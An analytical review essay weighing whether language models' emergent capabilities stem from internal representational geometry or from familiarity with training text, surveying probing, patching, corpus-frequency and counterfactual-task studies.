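# Whether Internal Representational Geometry or Input Familiarity Explains Emergent Capabilities in Language Models

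## The claim and what it would take to test it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Training also produces abilities that nobody set as a goal, such as adding three-digit numbers and unscrambling words, which large models can do but small ones cannot. Researchers call such abilities emergent and disagree about what produces them.

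One explanation is that a model can do a task because training has arranged its hidden states in a way that fits the structure of the task. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that the model computes for each token as it processes text. Researchers treat these lists as points in a space with many dimensions. The distances, directions and dimensions that describe how the points are arranged make up the model's representational geometry. The competing explanation is that a model succeeds on inputs that resemble its training text and gets worse as the resemblance fades. Whether the two explanations really compete is part of the dispute, since training on that text is what arranges the hidden states.

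### The two accounts

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, put the internal account in philosophical terms. They hold that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, so they look inside models for structures that make these connections and sort them into three tiers. The lowest tier is the feature, an internal representation that unites many descriptions of one thing. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in different languages. When researchers forced the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge. The middle tier consists of links between features, which let a model store the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist or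 follow a board game as the position changes. The top tier is a compact procedure that makes a list of memorised cases unnecessary. Their main example is a small network that memorised a table of sums and then, much later in training, switched to a general method of addition.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model's internal structure helps cause its outputs and enables it to handle cases outside its training examples. Showing that the structure exists is not enough to support this claim, because a lookup table has internal structure too.

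They call the opposing view deflationary and cite Emily Bender and her co-authors among its sources. On this view, a model predicts well because it has learned the surface statistics of its training text. The simplest such model is an n-gram model, which counts sequences of n words and so records how often "dog" and "cat" each follow "The best pet is a". The extreme case is the giant table of stored replies that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981.

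*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) makes a more careful case for doubt than the easily refuted version its opponents describe. It argues that outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contain or how the model does a given task, so a success may rest on memorised examples that resemble the test, or on shortcuts that fail elsewhere. It also suggests that training on so much text may amount to programming the network implicitly, which would make the network's abilities less surprising than they look.

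Beckmann and Queloz concede much of this. They describe models as a "motley mix" of parallel mechanisms, some general and some little better than stored fragments. They cite an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues ranked a model's weights by how much small changes to them raise the average error over many inputs. Removing the weights with little average effect suppressed the model's ability to recite text verbatim and answer factual questions from memory, but largely spared its logical reasoning. If this separation holds widely, neither account is true of models as a whole, and researchers have to decide between them for each ability.

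### What makes a capability emergent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, that an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Its graphs typically show performance staying flat and then climbing as models are scaled up. On a test of short addition and multiplication problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved abruptly at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, while Google's PaLM scored above chance at 540 billion.

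Wei and colleagues add that pre-training does not explicitly include these tasks. But web text contains plenty of sums, price lists and school exercises, even if nobody put them there as lessons, so an ability can be emergent in this sense even when the task is thoroughly familiar from training. Other researchers drop the condition about scale and, as Krakauer and colleagues note, use the word for any ability that developers did not specifically train. Together, the two usages describe an emergent capability as one that appears in larger or longer-trained models, that nobody explicitly trained for, and that was absent or near chance before.

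Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, doubted that the jumps were real. Suppose that a model's chance p of getting a single token right rises smoothly with its number of parameters N, for example as

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0.

If a task demands L correct tokens and gives no partial credit, then

accuracy ≈ p^L.

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this is false, but the resulting curves look like the published ones. For a five-digit answer, as p goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, accuracy goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, which looks like a breakthrough. Progress seems steady when measured by the expected number of wrong digits, L(1 − p), which falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25 over the same steps.

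Schaeffer and colleagues then re-scored the GPT-3 family's answers on two arithmetic tasks by the number of wrong tokens, and the sharp curves became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models were above chance on the original score. In BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that annotators had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, multiple-choice grade and exact match. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute a set of reported cases and say explicitly that their results do not rule out emergent abilities.

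Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that small models assigned steadily more probability to the right answers while their accuracy stayed flat, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. That defence is weak, because multiple-choice grading also imposes a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers a better one. It plots scores against pre-training loss, a model's average prediction error on text like its training data. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart, accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss had dropped below a certain value. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also questions what a smooth score means. If the correct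 sum is 7,305, an answer of 1,305 has only one wrong digit but is off by 6,000, so few people would consider it three-quarters correct.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, complicate both positions. They trained small models on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems, repeating the training with hundreds of random seeds, which set such things as a network's starting weights. At many model sizes the runs fell into two clusters, only one of which did well on the longer problems. The clusters remained when they switched to a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They saw the same split in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters, after they reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and trained each copy further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. A graph with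 one run per size therefore shows a jump wherever one run falls in the lower cluster and the run at the next size falls in the upper.

This result matters more to the dispute between geometry and familiarity than the debate over sharpness does. All of these runs had the same training data, so each test question was equally familiar to every run by any count taken from that data. Yet some runs succeeded and others failed. The networks must differ internally, but we cannot tell how from the scores alone.

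The metric objection does not settle the larger question, because a model that can do four-digit sums differs from one that cannot, even if the ability developed gradually. It does mean that anyone who matches a change in hidden states to a jump in ability needs a continuous score for the ability, because otherwise the match may be an artifact of the scoring.

Krakauer and colleagues would use the word "emergence" more strictly. In the study of complex systems, they write, it means that a system allows a new and shorter description at a higher level. Fluid dynamics, for example, uses bulk quantities such as mass and pressure and ignores individual molecules. They would call a language model's success emergent only if it comes with new coarse-grained representations inside the network, meaning a small set of internal variables that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights.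 Good test scores are never enough for them, and the signs they look for are reorganisation with scale, abrupt transitions, compression, new basic units of encoding, and competence that carries over to other tasks. This is the right kind of evidence, but requiring it by definition would decide the dispute in advance, because no ability could count as emergent until someone had found the representation behind it. The proposal is more useful as a hypothesis about abilities already identified from behaviour.

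### Probes, patching and circuits

A small example from Beckmann and Queloz introduces the tools. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Although it received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, it continued games with legal moves. It did so even after an opening move that the researchers had excluded from the training data, along with all the games that follow from it, which are a quarter of all possible games.

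After each move, the model has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. In a simplified example with only two numbers, the state in one game might be x = (1.5, −0.5). To find out whether the state records who owns the disc on square D6, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that learns a list of weights w and an offset b from many hidden states labeled with the right answers. The probe computes w·x + b, and a positive result means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. With w = (2, 1) and b = −1, the state above gives 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which means yes. A state of (−0.5, 1) from another game gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which means no. The weights w also define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a state along that direction changes the probe's output for D6.

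Li and colleagues first used simple probes of this kind to look for black and white discs, and the error rates were high. A more flexible probe reduced the error to 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, and simple probes recovered the whole board almost perfectly. So a probe may fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong property. A successful probe can also mislead, because a hidden state may hold information that the model never uses.

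Patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. A researcher runs the model on a game where the player to move owns D6 and saves a hidden state. The researcher then runs it on a game where the opponent owns D6 and replaces the hidden state at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the model now predicts moves that would be legal in the first game, something in the saved state causes the prediction. A whole state carries every difference between the two games, so a more precise experiment changes only the part that concerns D6. Both teams ran similar experiments in which they edited the representation of a disc directly, and the model switched to moves that were legal only on the edited board.

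Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the board representation clearly plays a causal role, but Krakauer and colleagues call the evidence for this weak. The edits show that the representation can influence the output. It is less certain how much of ordinary play depends on it, and Nanda and colleagues found that the model seemed to rely on it less in the last moves of a game.

A circuit is the set of components that carries out a computation, while geometry is the arrangement of the states those components operate on. In Othello-GPT, a circuit would include the parts that read the earlier moves, compute that the latest disc flipped D6 and write the result into the hidden state, as well as the parts that read that result and raise the score of a move it makes legal. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching components off and seeing what the model can no longer do.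 Circuits and geometry need separate names because a messy circuit can produce a simple geometry. Lin and colleagues found that Othello-GPT relies partly on narrow local rules, such as one that applies only when a player moves to A4 while certain neighbouring squares are occupied. The same network therefore offers evidence to both sides, since defenders of the statistical view can cite these rules and defenders of geometry can cite its representation of the board.

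### How familiar is an input?

Familiarity sounds simpler than geometry and is nearly as hard to pin down. Exposure counts record how often a word, a number or a fact occurs in the training text. N-gram overlap is the share of an input's n-word runs that also occur there. Both require access to the training text, which outsiders usually lack. Perplexity requires only the model. If the model gives probability p_t to the t-th token of an input with T tokens, then

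perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t).

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text, and a lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. Semantic nearness is measured as the distance between the vector for an input and the vectors for the closest passages in the training text. A separate model produces these vectors, placing similar meanings close together.

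These measures can disagree badly. Changing the names and numbers in a famous puzzle and rephrasing its sentences reduces the overlap to almost nothing but hardly changes the semantic nearness. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes research in which models pieced memories together from partly overlapping passages, called fuzzy duplicates, as well as from exact copies. It also describes how engineers who remove duplicates from training data have moved beyond matching strings to matching meanings. A test that screens only for exact overlap may therefore overstate how new its questions are.

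The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a prompt repeats a long random string several times. The string almost certainly never appeared in the training text, so counts and overlap are zero. Perplexity still falls after the first copy, because language models have induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The low perplexity comes from the prompt and a general copying procedure, not from past exposure to the string.

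A more serious problem with perplexity is that it already depends on the geometry it is meant to be compared with, because a model computes its token probabilities from its last hidden states. If perplexity predicts success better than a probe does, that does not show that training text explains success better than representation does. Semantic nearness has a milder form of this problem because it is measured using another model's geometry. Only counts and overlap come from the text alone, and a study that compares familiarity with geometry needs at least one measure of that kind.

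### Three meanings of "rather than"

The claim that geometry rather than familiarity explains an ability may mean that, across many test items or many models, a measure of geometry predicts success better than a measure of familiarity does.

The claim may instead be about the causal path by which the model produces an answer. The question is then whether changing the hidden states would change the answer while the input stays the same.

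Or the claim may be about where the ability came from. Nearly everything a model does is bound to come in large part from its training text. Beckmann and Queloz themselves hold that a model forms a feature only if the feature helps it predict text. But the text need not be the only cause. In the experiment with the table of sums, the network moved from memorising to the general method only when the training procedure also penalised large weights.

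An example with invented numbers shows how these meanings differ. Let F be the familiarity of a test item, G a measure of how well the hidden states are arranged for it, and A the model's accuracy on it, all scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one more unit of F raises G by 0.8, one more unit of G raises A by 0.5, and one more unit of F also raises A by 0.1 through a direct route that bypasses the geometry, such as a stored answer.

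| Route from familiarity to accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|
| Through geometry | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Direct | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.5 |

Statisticians call this mediation, with geometry (G) as the mediator. Raising familiarity by one unit raises accuracy by 0.5 units, and 0.4 of that increase (80%) passes through geometry. Familiarity and geometry therefore both explain accuracy, and it makes no sense to ask which is the real explanation.

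A researcher who looks only at prediction would find that accuracy correlates at 0.58 with geometry (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8) and at 0.50 with familiarity. In a regression with both measures, familiarity would add almost nothing to what geometry already predicts. Geometry would be the better predictor, but it would be wrong to infer that familiarity does not matter.

The conclusion also depends on how accurately the researcher measures geometry and familiarity. If a noisy probe's readings correlate at only 0.7 with the true geometry, the same regression puts the direct effect of familiarity at about 0.40 and attributes only about a fifth of the total effect to geometry, even though the model hasn't changed. Measuring either variable crudely makes the other look like the better explanation. These calculations also assume that no outside factor affects both geometry and accuracy. Simplicity could well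 be such a factor, since simple items may be common in text, easy to represent and easy to answer. Patching largely avoids this problem because it changes the hidden state without changing the item.

### What would count against each account

The geometric account would lose support if the ability survived after researchers removed or scrambled the supposed structure, if models that fail at a task had the same structure as models that succeed, or if the structure formed only after the ability appeared. By itself, a good probe result is weak evidence for the account. When Li and colleagues mapped the directions their probes had found, the map resembled an Othello board, but probes trained on random transformations of the moves also produced a weaker, more jumbled version of the pattern. Some of the apparent geometry may therefore come from the probing method.

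If accuracy stayed level as test items became less similar to anything in the training text, that would be evidence against the familiarity explanation, provided that the similarity measure accounted for paraphrases and near-copies. Deleting the relevant text and retraining is a stricter test, because an ability that survived the deletion would be difficult to attribute to exposure. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found are already evidence against any version in which text counts alone determine success. Defenders of familiarity also have to specify their measure beforehand, because no result could refute their explanation if they took every success on a new item as proof that the item resembled the training text in some way.

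Most of these findings would count against one account without establishing the other. Testing for mediation, in which training text produces an ability through geometry, requires a combined experiment. Researchers would train two models that differ only in whether their training text covers some topic. If the model without that text lacked both the ability and the corresponding geometry, they would align the two models' hidden states and patch in the missing structure from the other model. If the ability returns, the text produced it through the geometry. If it does not, either the text produced the ability in some other way or the patch failed to transfer the relevant structure.

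## Corpus studies of exposure and success

Most of the evidence for the familiarity account is correlational, because deleting text and retraining a model is expensive. Researchers take a model whose training text is public, count how often the components of each test question occur in that text, and compare the counts with the model's accuracy. Accuracy usually rises with the count, sometimes steeply.

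### Common numbers and rare facts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, made this comparison for arithmetic. Their main model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and whose developers trained it on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English documents. They counted the whole numbers in the Pile, then had GPT-J multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50 and averaged its accuracy for each first number. Their measure, the performance gap, compares the most frequent tenth of the first numbers with the least frequent tenth:

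Δ = accuracy(top 10%) − accuracy(bottom 10%).

Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J on arithmetic with two solved examples in the prompt. It got 36% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the tenth of problems whose numbers were most frequent in its training data, the Pile, than on the tenth whose numbers were least frequent. On addition it got 88% right, with a gap of 17 points. It was also more than 20 points more accurate when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23, although even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile. The researchers argue that a model with a general method of multiplication would do about equally well on 23 and 24.

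The gap disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-J converted every number correctly. Because a perfect score leaves no room for a gap, this result shows only that frequency stops mattering once a model has mastered a task, and it may still have mattered before then.

The natural way to measure exposure to a fact is to count documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. To find these documents, they ran 2.1 terabytes of training text through software that recognises named people, places and things. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest BLOOM model (176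 billion parameters) correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000.

The counts of relevant documents are only a rough measure of exposure. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some of it. Random errors usually weaken a correlation, so accuracy may depend on exposure more than the graphs show. It was also essential to count documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Among questions where fewer than five documents did so, the number of documents that mentioned just one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

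*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found the same decline in GPT-4 as questions moved from popular subjects to obscure ones. But GPT-4 answered only 48% of its general-knowledge questions correctly even for the most popular group, so heavy exposure does not guarantee a correct answer. Exposure also cannot explain the differences between models that share a training corpus. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, although the document counts were the same for both. Document counts are good at predicting which questions a given model will get right, but much worse at answering the question emergence raises, which is why an ability appears in a large model and not in a small one.

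### Probability where only the rule should matter

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) extended the familiarity account from facts to rules in *Embers of Autoregression*. They predicted that training on next-word prediction would make a model do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. It would also do better when the correct output is probable text, even if the task has only one right answer. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

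One of their test cases was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. "Well" becomes "Jryy" with a shift of 13, known as rot-13, and "Ygnn" with a shift of 2. Anyone who can count backwards through the alphabet can decode any message in either cipher.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and very improbable versions by also shuffling the words, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When they encoded the sentences in rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Encoding was harder for GPT-4, and the probability of the input mattered less, with 21% accuracy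 on ordinary sentences and 11% on shuffled ones. GPT-4 also did better with rot-13 than with a shift of 2, which is about 60 times rarer in Internet text.

That mistake reads like a guess at a plausible sentence, and Bayes' rule shows how such a guess can win:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every output but one, and P(output) would be irrelevant. Suppose instead that it knows the cipher imperfectly, and the coded letters are nine times as probable under the right word as under a wrong one. If the wrong word is thirty times as common in that position, the product of the two factors is 30/9, or about 3.3, times as large for the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues claim that anything trained to predict text under uncertainty should behave as if it did this calculation, not that models actually carry it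 out.

Their claims are about which tasks are harder for a model, and they asked most questions without prompting the model to reason step by step, so the effects might not hold in a model trained to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested one such model, OpenAI's o1. It did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests but still showed the same qualitative patterns. That result covers one early reasoning model, and much stronger ones have followed.

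### Is rare just another word for hard?

In all of these comparisons, the rare items may also be harder. Small and round numbers, for instance, are both common in text and easy to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues drew the second number from the same range each time, but they could not make 37 as easy to multiply as 10, and they say they are not making a causal claim. The two ciphers also differ in difficulty. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, moving 13 places backward gives the same result as moving 13 forward, so a model that confuses the direction will still decode rot-13 correctly but will fail with a shift of 2.

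The familiarity explanation is easier to defend for factual questions. Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, and found that annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models given the right Wikipedia paragraph with each question showed the same trend. Rare facts are therefore not harder to read off a page. They may still be harder to learn, which the human results don't test because the annotators could see the text and didn't rely on memory.

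The retraining experiment avoids this problem. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They sampled 100 trivia questions at each level of relevant-document frequency, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did poorly on questions that had few. Since both models answered the same questions, the difficulty of the questions cannot explain the drop. But the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, and the researchers compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. Comparing them on other questions too would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

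The cipher results hold up well against the same objection when we compare outputs rather than shift sizes. Shuffling the words of a sentence leaves each word unchanged, so decoding it letter by letter takes the same work. But GPT-4's accuracy fell as the sentences became less probable, which is good evidence that familiarity affected the result on a task with a fixed rule. The role of familiarity in arithmetic remains uncertain because none of these studies varied how often a model saw the number 23 while keeping everything else constant.

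Even where exposure does cause success, these studies cannot tell whether it works through geometry, because none of them measured representations alongside frequency.

### Phrase pairs in translation, trivia and reasoning

Counting single numbers or names ignores the connection between a question and its answer. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tried to count that connection directly. From a set of questions with known answers, they collected pairs of short phrases, one from the question and one from the answer, that were semantically near each other. For translation, a pair might be a Spanish phrase and its English counterpart. They then counted the documents in the training text that contained both phrases and estimated

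P(answer phrase | question phrase) = C(both phrases) / C(question phrase),

where C is a count in the training text. If a Spanish phrase occurs 1,000 times and 50 documents contain both it and the English counterpart, the estimate is 0.05. Finally, they compared these estimates with the probabilities that a language model gave to the same answer phrases in the test. They call the rank correlation between the two distributional memorisation. It is high if the model finds an answer phrase likely where the training text makes it likely.

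They applied this to Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, after checking that no long stretches of the test questions appeared there. Models with more than about 410 million parameters generally scored higher on items with more matching pairs. Smaller models scored near zero on translation and trivia regardless of the number of pairs. The abstract of another version of the study, *Generalization vs. Memorization*, explicitly links this result to emergence and reports that pairs in the corpus matter more as models grow. On this evidence, relevant text is necessary for the ability to appear but not sufficient.

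The results for translation favour generalisation. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation at any model size, and the larger models produced more phrase pairs that no training document contained. They suggest that the models transfer translation skills between languages. However, scores did rise with the number of pairs. This comparison covers only six languages, with Hungarian at the low end and French at the high end. French also shares far more vocabulary with English than Hungarian does, so its higher scores may partly reflect an easier task.

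The familiarity account had its best result on factual questions. On TriviaQA, the correlation was above 0.35 for three-word phrases, and memorisation and accuracy both increased with model size. Wang and colleagues also rewrote the prompt instructions to resemble the training text either as closely or as little as possible. All five models they tried scored higher on trivia questions with the familiar wording, by 0.3 to 19 points. There was also a correlation above 0.25 on the MMLU exam subjects that mostly require knowledge, but it shrank as the models grew.

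The evidence for memorisation was weaker on reasoning tasks. For three-word phrases, the correlation was smaller in MMLU subjects that require calculation or logic than in knowledge subjects, but for five-word phrases it was about the same. GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, showed no significant correlation in Pythia or in OLMo, another open model family. Less familiar instructions improved GSM8K scores, but never by more than 1.6 points.

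Wang and colleagues conclude that generalisation drives progress on reasoning. But they define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so a model whose answers departed from the training text at random would also count as generalising. This weakens the GSM8K result, because Pythia solved fewer than 5% of the problems and the researchers had to score the wording of its solutions instead. When a model usually gets the answer wrong, a low correlation is weak evidence about how it reasons.

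To look for causes, they also estimated how much training on particular documents had reduced a model's error on particular test items. Among the largest models, this influence was greatest for trivia and smallest for translation, which is consistent with the correlations. However, they sampled only 50 documents per test item, so the estimates cover only a small part of a very large corpus.

### When a search finds no match

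Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched training text by meaning in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, because string searches miss paraphrases. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with fully public training text. They split the text into chunks of 512 tokens and computed a vector for each. For every passage a model generated, they retrieved the 100 nearest chunks, then used a more precise method to find the closest match at lengths from 50 to 500 tokens.

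Raw similarity scores are hard to interpret because some subjects produce similar texts. Davydov and colleagues therefore divided each score by the median score for human-written text outside the training data. A result of 1 means the passage is as close to the training text as human writing of the same kind, and a higher number means it is closer.

Under this measure, the models drew on training text over longer stretches than earlier string searches had suggested. Among correct answers, solutions to GSM8K problems were closer to the training text than answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues found no memorisation on GSM8K, but the two studies measure different things, so their results may not conflict. A school maths solution can be written out in a limited number of ways, so a correct one will resemble many others even if the model worked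 it out.

Davydov and colleagues also found that the larger SmolLM2 models stayed closer to the training text than the smaller ones, which again counts against the idea that generalisation grows with size. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers looked only at correct answers and so scored the models on different sets of problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model solved 394 GSM8K problems, while the 360-million-parameter one solved 40.

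Instruction tuning, the additional training that makes a model follow requests, made the answers more novel. An example from Davydov and colleagues gives reason to doubt that novelty is a sign of understanding. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it was not harmful and scored 4.88, meaning the answer was very close to the training text. The tuned model's answer warned of a digestive blockage and scored 0.51. The researchers count both answers as correct, but the more novel one is more misleading, because the benchmark's reference answer is that the gum passes through the digestive system.

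Semantic search can find close paraphrases that a string search misses, and defenders of the familiarity explanation can cite them. But a close match shows only that the information was available, not that the model used it.

### Was the answer looked up?

If a model has stored an answer to one exact question, then small changes to the question should make it fail. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used this idea to test eight open models that write and analyse computer code on 19 sets of test problems. Other researchers have altered general benchmarks with the same aim. Djiré and colleagues made increasingly strong changes to each prompt, all small enough that a person would ignore them, and recorded the largest drop in performance from one level to the next:

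sensitivity = max over j of (m_j − m_{j+1}),

where m_j is the average performance at level j. StarCoder reached sensitivities of up to 0.8 on some benchmarks, including APPS, a set of programming problems, and its training data did include APPS. QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. On Defects4J, a collection of software bugs that many researchers suspect has leaked into training data, sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, a suspect collection of security fixes, it was below 0.1.

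A sensitivity score, whether high or low, is weak evidence of whether a model has memorised. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score may mean that a model never learned the underlying principle and barely solved the original version. A low score could mean that the model has generalised, but a model that fails at every level also scores low because its performance cannot fall further. Defenders of the familiarity explanation could add that a model may have seen a famous bug in so many versions that it recognises the altered ones. Djiré and colleagues cannot rule this out because they mostly infer exposure from behaviour instead of counting it.

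Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approached the question from the training documents. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and asked which documents had most affected their answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. Removing each document and retraining would answer this exactly, but at impossible cost. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model:

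influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The last term, ∇L, describes how document x pushes on the weights during training, and ∇f describes how the model's score for its own answer changes with the weights. H, the curvature of the training loss, determines how far a push moves the weights. A document has a strong influence if the change it causes in the weights also changes the score.

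Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents in this way for each question and searched the top 500 for the answer.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, but the documents containing them had not ranked as influential. Documents that show how to do the calculation did rank highly. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line between two points, the larger model's top 100 documents included a formula or code for computing slopes. The documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas for most factual questions the helpful documents differed from question to question. Control questions that looked like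 the maths questions but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern, though some of the overlap seemed to come from how the steps were formatted.

This is the best evidence against simple lookup in any of the corpus studies, but it has a serious gap. The 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, are only a sample of the training text, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the answers might come from rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely because the highest-ranked documents are so clearly relevant and the questions involve only simple sums. Their estimates also leave out the attention layers and later fine-tuning, either of which may matter for reasoning.

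Defenders of the familiarity explanation can argue that a model succeeds because it has seen the procedure many times, without claiming that it looks answers up. The results from Ruis and colleagues fit this argument well. But if documents about slopes help with any slope, the frequency of the particular numbers in a question should hardly matter, and in GPT-J it mattered a great deal. The difference may come from how well the models had learned the task. Ruis and colleagues chose only tasks on which their models were right at least 80% of the time. GPT-J got 36% of its multiplications right, and the gap between its accuracy on common and rare numbers was much smaller for addition, where it was usually right. Models may therefore depend on particular numbers when they have only partly learned a skill, and depend on them less as they acquire a general method.

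## Behavioural tests that rule out memorised answers

Counting how often a model saw an item in training requires the training text, which the companies behind the strongest models do not publish. Behavioural tests avoid this problem by controlling the questions instead. If the answer to a question is in no training text, a model that gets it right cannot have retrieved a stored copy. A design feature that rules out retrieval in this way is called a memorisation control. Researchers have built such controls by changing the rules of familiar tasks, writing new questions for old exams, moving step by step away from known chess positions, and setting problems that have no published answer.

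### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a background condition of each, such as the number base used in addition. Nearly all text about addition assumes base 10. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches 9, so 35 + 48 makes 84 instead of 83. Adding columns and carrying works the same way, but a memorised base-10 sum gives the wrong answer. A model with a general procedure should therefore do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while a model whose procedure works only in base 10 should do worse.

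The model could also do worse because it did not follow the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums when it was prompted to reason step by step.

| Base | No examples | 16 worked examples | Comprehension check |
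|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. The familiarity account predicts this result. Misunderstanding the instruction cannot explain much of the shortfall in base 9, since GPT-4 passed 90% of the checks.

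The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a four-move chess opening was legal 88% of the time with the usual starting position and 54% of the time with the knights and bishops swapped. Guessing would give 50%. It still answered every question about the new starting squares correctly. It correctly worked out what short programs would do 74% of the time in ordinary Python and 25% of the time in an invented version that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. It placed objects on a map correctly 98% of the time, but only 9% of the time after Wu and colleagues rotated the compass directions by 180 degrees. Its accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 99% to 83%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

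These drops are good evidence that GPT-4 relied on something specific to the usual rules, but they don't show that it was reciting answers. Wu and colleagues place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, partly because models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones.

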